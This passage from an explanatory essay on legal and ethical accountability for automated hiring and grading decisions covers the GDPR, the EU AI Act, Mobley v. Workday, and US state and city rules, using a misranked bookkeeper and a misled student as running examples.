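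When an automated system fails, blame can also wrongly fall on a person who had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and a confused crew had to take over. In the bookkeeper's case, the recruiter is in the crumple zone, having signed the rejection without choosing the software or having time to read 500 applications. Green raises the same worry in a critique of human oversight.

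Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018 for meaningful human control of an automated system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The employer wants someone who can keep accounts, so software that counts two years of bookkeeping against an applicant fails this condition. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. The employer fails this condition if nobody involved knew that the software might misread self-employment, or if the only person who knew thought someone else was responsible.

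Software could reject applicants without a person approving each decision and still be under meaningful control, if it responded to the right reasons and a well-informed manager answered for it. A recruiter who signs every rejection without reading the applications does not help meet either condition. It is hard to prove that a system meets both. An employer can test whether the software responds to the right reasons (tracking) by changing relevant and irrelevant facts in many CVs and comparing the rankings, but there is no similar test of how well a manager understands the software.

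### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

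Under European regulators' guidance, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the software recommends, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Another way to avoid it is to have one company produce a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice largely ruled this out in December 2023, in a case where a bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If SCHUFA had won, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

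The case was about credit, but the reasoning seems to apply to the bookkeeper. The employer rejected 475 people on rank alone, so both the employer and the company that produced the ranking may have obligations to them under Article 22. The position of the 25 people whose applications the recruiter read is less clear, because the court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it.

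In February 2025 the same court decided what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

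For the bookkeeper, a good explanation would be that the software counted her last two years as unemployment, and that she would have ranked 18th if it had counted them as work. She could immediately dispute being counted as unemployed. If a language model produced the ranking, the employer could rerun the model with the fact corrected, but would have to run both versions several times to be sure the correction caused the change.

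The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically on most of the legal grounds they use for handling personal data, including their own legitimate interests. They still have to tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a token signature doesn't exempt an employer from these rules.

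A British employer could therefore let software reject the bookkeeper without her consent, as long as a person reconsidered her application if she asked. The protection then depends much more on whether applicants know their rights and have the energy to use them.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. It lists certain uses in education and employment as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In May 2026 the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A company can't make its CV-ranking system low-risk by requiring a recruiter to approve the ranking.

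The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on those who develop and use them. The developer must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. Overseers should be aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An employer or school that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it. Someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

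These rules don't yet protect the bookkeeper. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for high-risk systems in education and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission's guidelines are also a non-binding draft, with the final version due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system with a listed use if it does only one of the following:

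- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting university applications by the level of study applied for.
- **An improvement to finished human work**, such as checking an exam paper for ambiguous wording. The system must not produce a substantially different result.
- **A check for unusual patterns in past decisions**, such as a teacher suddenly marking much more harshly. A person must properly review anything it flags.
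- **A preparatory task**, such as indexing or translating documents. A recommendation on a particular case goes too far.

The company that makes the system decides whether it qualifies for an exemption, and has an incentive to claim one. To limit this, the draft guidelines interpret the exemptions narrowly. They also treat linked systems as a single system when their combined output affects a decision, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting a CV ranker into small parts that look harmless.

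None of the exemptions apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, reliability or behaviour.

### Essay comments, exam marks and a CV ranking

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that gives students private comments on their essays isn't high-risk. The Commission distinguishes formative from summative evaluation much as Scriven and Bloom did, and the rule on learning outcomes covers only summative evaluation. An app that students choose to use outside their course is normally not high-risk either.

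The classification changes if the same information starts to affect grades. In one of the Commission's examples, a learning assistant gives students feedback and also produces a report with grades at the end of each unit. If the teacher uses those reports to decide final grades, the assistant is high-risk. A school that buys an essay tool for private comments and later asks to see the scores may therefore take on new legal duties.

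Under EU law, an AI exam marker is high-risk even if it only proposes marks for an examiner to confirm. England is stricter and doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker for regulated qualifications.

A harder case is an exam board that has AI mark every script after the examiner and sends large disagreements to a senior examiner. This resembles the exempt tool that checks for unusual marking, but that tool may only compare decisions with past patterns and must not propose a new assessment. An AI that marks each script again does propose a new assessment, so it is probably high-risk. That classification may discourage a use of AI that would catch human errors, but a second look can lower a student's mark as well as raise it.

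The CV ranker is the clearest case because it profiles applicants, using personal data to evaluate their likely performance at work. Ranking them is also more than a narrow procedural task or mere preparation. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format could be exempt if an employer used it separately, but probably not if it fed the ranker.

The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and it doesn't mention reviewing papers or code. Using an AI-text detector to reject conference papers, as NeurIPS did, therefore doesn't by itself make the detector a high-risk system. An author in the EU might still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but would have to show that the rejection affected them as significantly as, say, losing a job opportunity.

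### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no national law like the AI Act, so challenges to hiring software rely mainly on discrimination law. The most important is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

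Workday sells software to employers and doesn't hire people for them, so Mobley had to explain why it should be liable. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes his argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the claim proceed on that theory. Under that theory, a software company can be liable for discrimination in whatever part of applicant selection employers delegate to it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the court wanted to avoid a loophole in which neither the employer nor the software company was liable. The ruling only established that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a case.

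In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday then argued that the federal law against age discrimination doesn't let job applicants sue over apparently neutral practices that disadvantage older people. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The issue could still come up in a later appeal.

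On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to make those 15,000 people sue separately and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that:

- each employer chose which features to switch on and how to set them up
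- there is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000
- applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from almost 500 that didn't

The comparison of employers is weaker than it sounds because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly describe rejections, whether or not the employers used AI. A better test would compare how often each group of employers rejected older applicants, but Workday says the data both sides obtained for the case don't include applicants' ages.

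The argument about missing evidence is stronger, and it shows a problem for individual applicants, who usually can't tell whether software ranked them or a recruiter read and disliked their CVs. If the 15,000 have to sue separately, each will need to find that out, and many will probably give up. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

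Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has narrowed its own enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, supported Mobley's agency theory in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of unequal effects alone, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

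### State and city rules

Several states and New York City have written their own rules on AI in hiring. The table lists the main ones as of early December 2026.

| Place | When the rule applies | What applicants get | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | From January 2027, if AI materially influences the decision | Notice, an account of AI's role after a rejection, correction of wrong facts and a chance of human review | Attorney general only |
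| Illinois | Since January 2026, if an employer uses AI in hiring | Notice, and protection from AI use with discriminatory effects | State human rights department and courts |
| California privacy rules | From January 2027, if AI replaces human decision-making at a business covered by the state's privacy law | Notice and access to information about the decision, with an opt-out or appeal in some cases | State privacy agency and attorney general |
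| New York City | Since July 2023, if AI substantially assists or replaces human judgment | Notice and a published yearly bias audit | City consumer and worker protection department |

California's civil rights rules have also applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems since October 2025. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

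Colorado and California would treat the recruiter differently. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that California's privacy rules apply only when nobody with the necessary knowledge and authority reviews the output and other relevant information. The rules would therefore seem to cover the 475 unread applications, but probably not the 25 that the recruiter read carefully. Colorado's rules apply if a ranking affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final choice.

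California's right to an opt-out or appeal has an exception that could exclude the bookkeeper. The right doesn't apply to a hiring tool that only assesses whether people can do the job, provided the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The tool assessed her inaccurately, but the employer could point to its overall accuracy, and one mistake wouldn't prove that it doesn't work.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* would help her more. The employer must describe the software's role within 30 days of rejecting her and explain how to get more information. She could correct the false record of unemployment but couldn't demand a correction to the score itself. She could also ask for a review by someone who is trained, has the power to change the decision, considers the original evidence and "does not default to the system output".

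However, the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Reviewing all 475 unread applications at ten minutes each would take about 79 hours, which an employer could reasonably refuse to do. If only one applicant in ten asked, the reviews would take about eight hours, and refusing would be hard to justify. A bigger problem is that someone else may already have the job. In that case, a review could at most give the bookkeeper a fair chance at the next vacancy.

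Colorado also divides liability between software developers and employers according to fault, and cancels some contract terms that would shift it between them, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*. But a job applicant can't sue under this law. The attorney general intends to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a phrase Crenshaw (2026) quotes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wants a delay of at least a year because the final rules will appear only shortly before they take effect.

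New York City has the longest record of enforcement, and it isn't encouraging. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published bias audits and 13 had published notices. Some of the others may not have used AI in hiring, or may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools because their recruiters had enough discretion. The researchers couldn't tell, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to publish that decision.

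The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Fines of up to $1,500 a day do little to deter companies if the city rarely detects violations. The city also relied heavily on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a hiring algorithm they don't know about.

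### Bad advice with no decision to appeal

Suppose an AI tool tells a student that a sound argument in her essay is wrong. She deletes it and loses five marks. An appeal would fail, because the examiner correctly marked the essay she handed in. The tool's maker can reply that she was free to ignore the comment, and the university that using the tool was optional.

Most of the laws above don't help a student who loses marks because of AI feedback. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't cover private feedback, and the GDPR's Article 22 and Colorado's law apply only to decisions about a person. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. She could try to sue for negligence or under consumer law, but proving that one comment lost her five marks would be difficult and probably not worth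 the money.

Lighter rules for feedback are mostly reasonable. The student could have checked the comment or asked her teacher, whereas the bookkeeper couldn't do anything about a ranking she never saw. If every mistaken comment created a right to compensation, universities would probably stop offering the tools, including the ones that help students.

But this defence is weaker when students have to use the tool, or when they know too little to judge its advice. The total harm can also be large even if each student loses little. If 10,000 students use a tool and 3% delete a sound argument because of it, 300 essays get worse. Perhaps none of those students will find out why, and individual appeals won't reveal the problem.

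The university can find bad advice by having teachers check a random sample of the tool's comments and the edits that followed. It should also give students a simple way to report bad advice, and name someone who can change or withdraw the tool. That person should have to report the error rate to a body that includes students and can end the contract. These measures would not restore any student's five lost marks, but they would make someone accountable for the tool's advice on the 300 essays.
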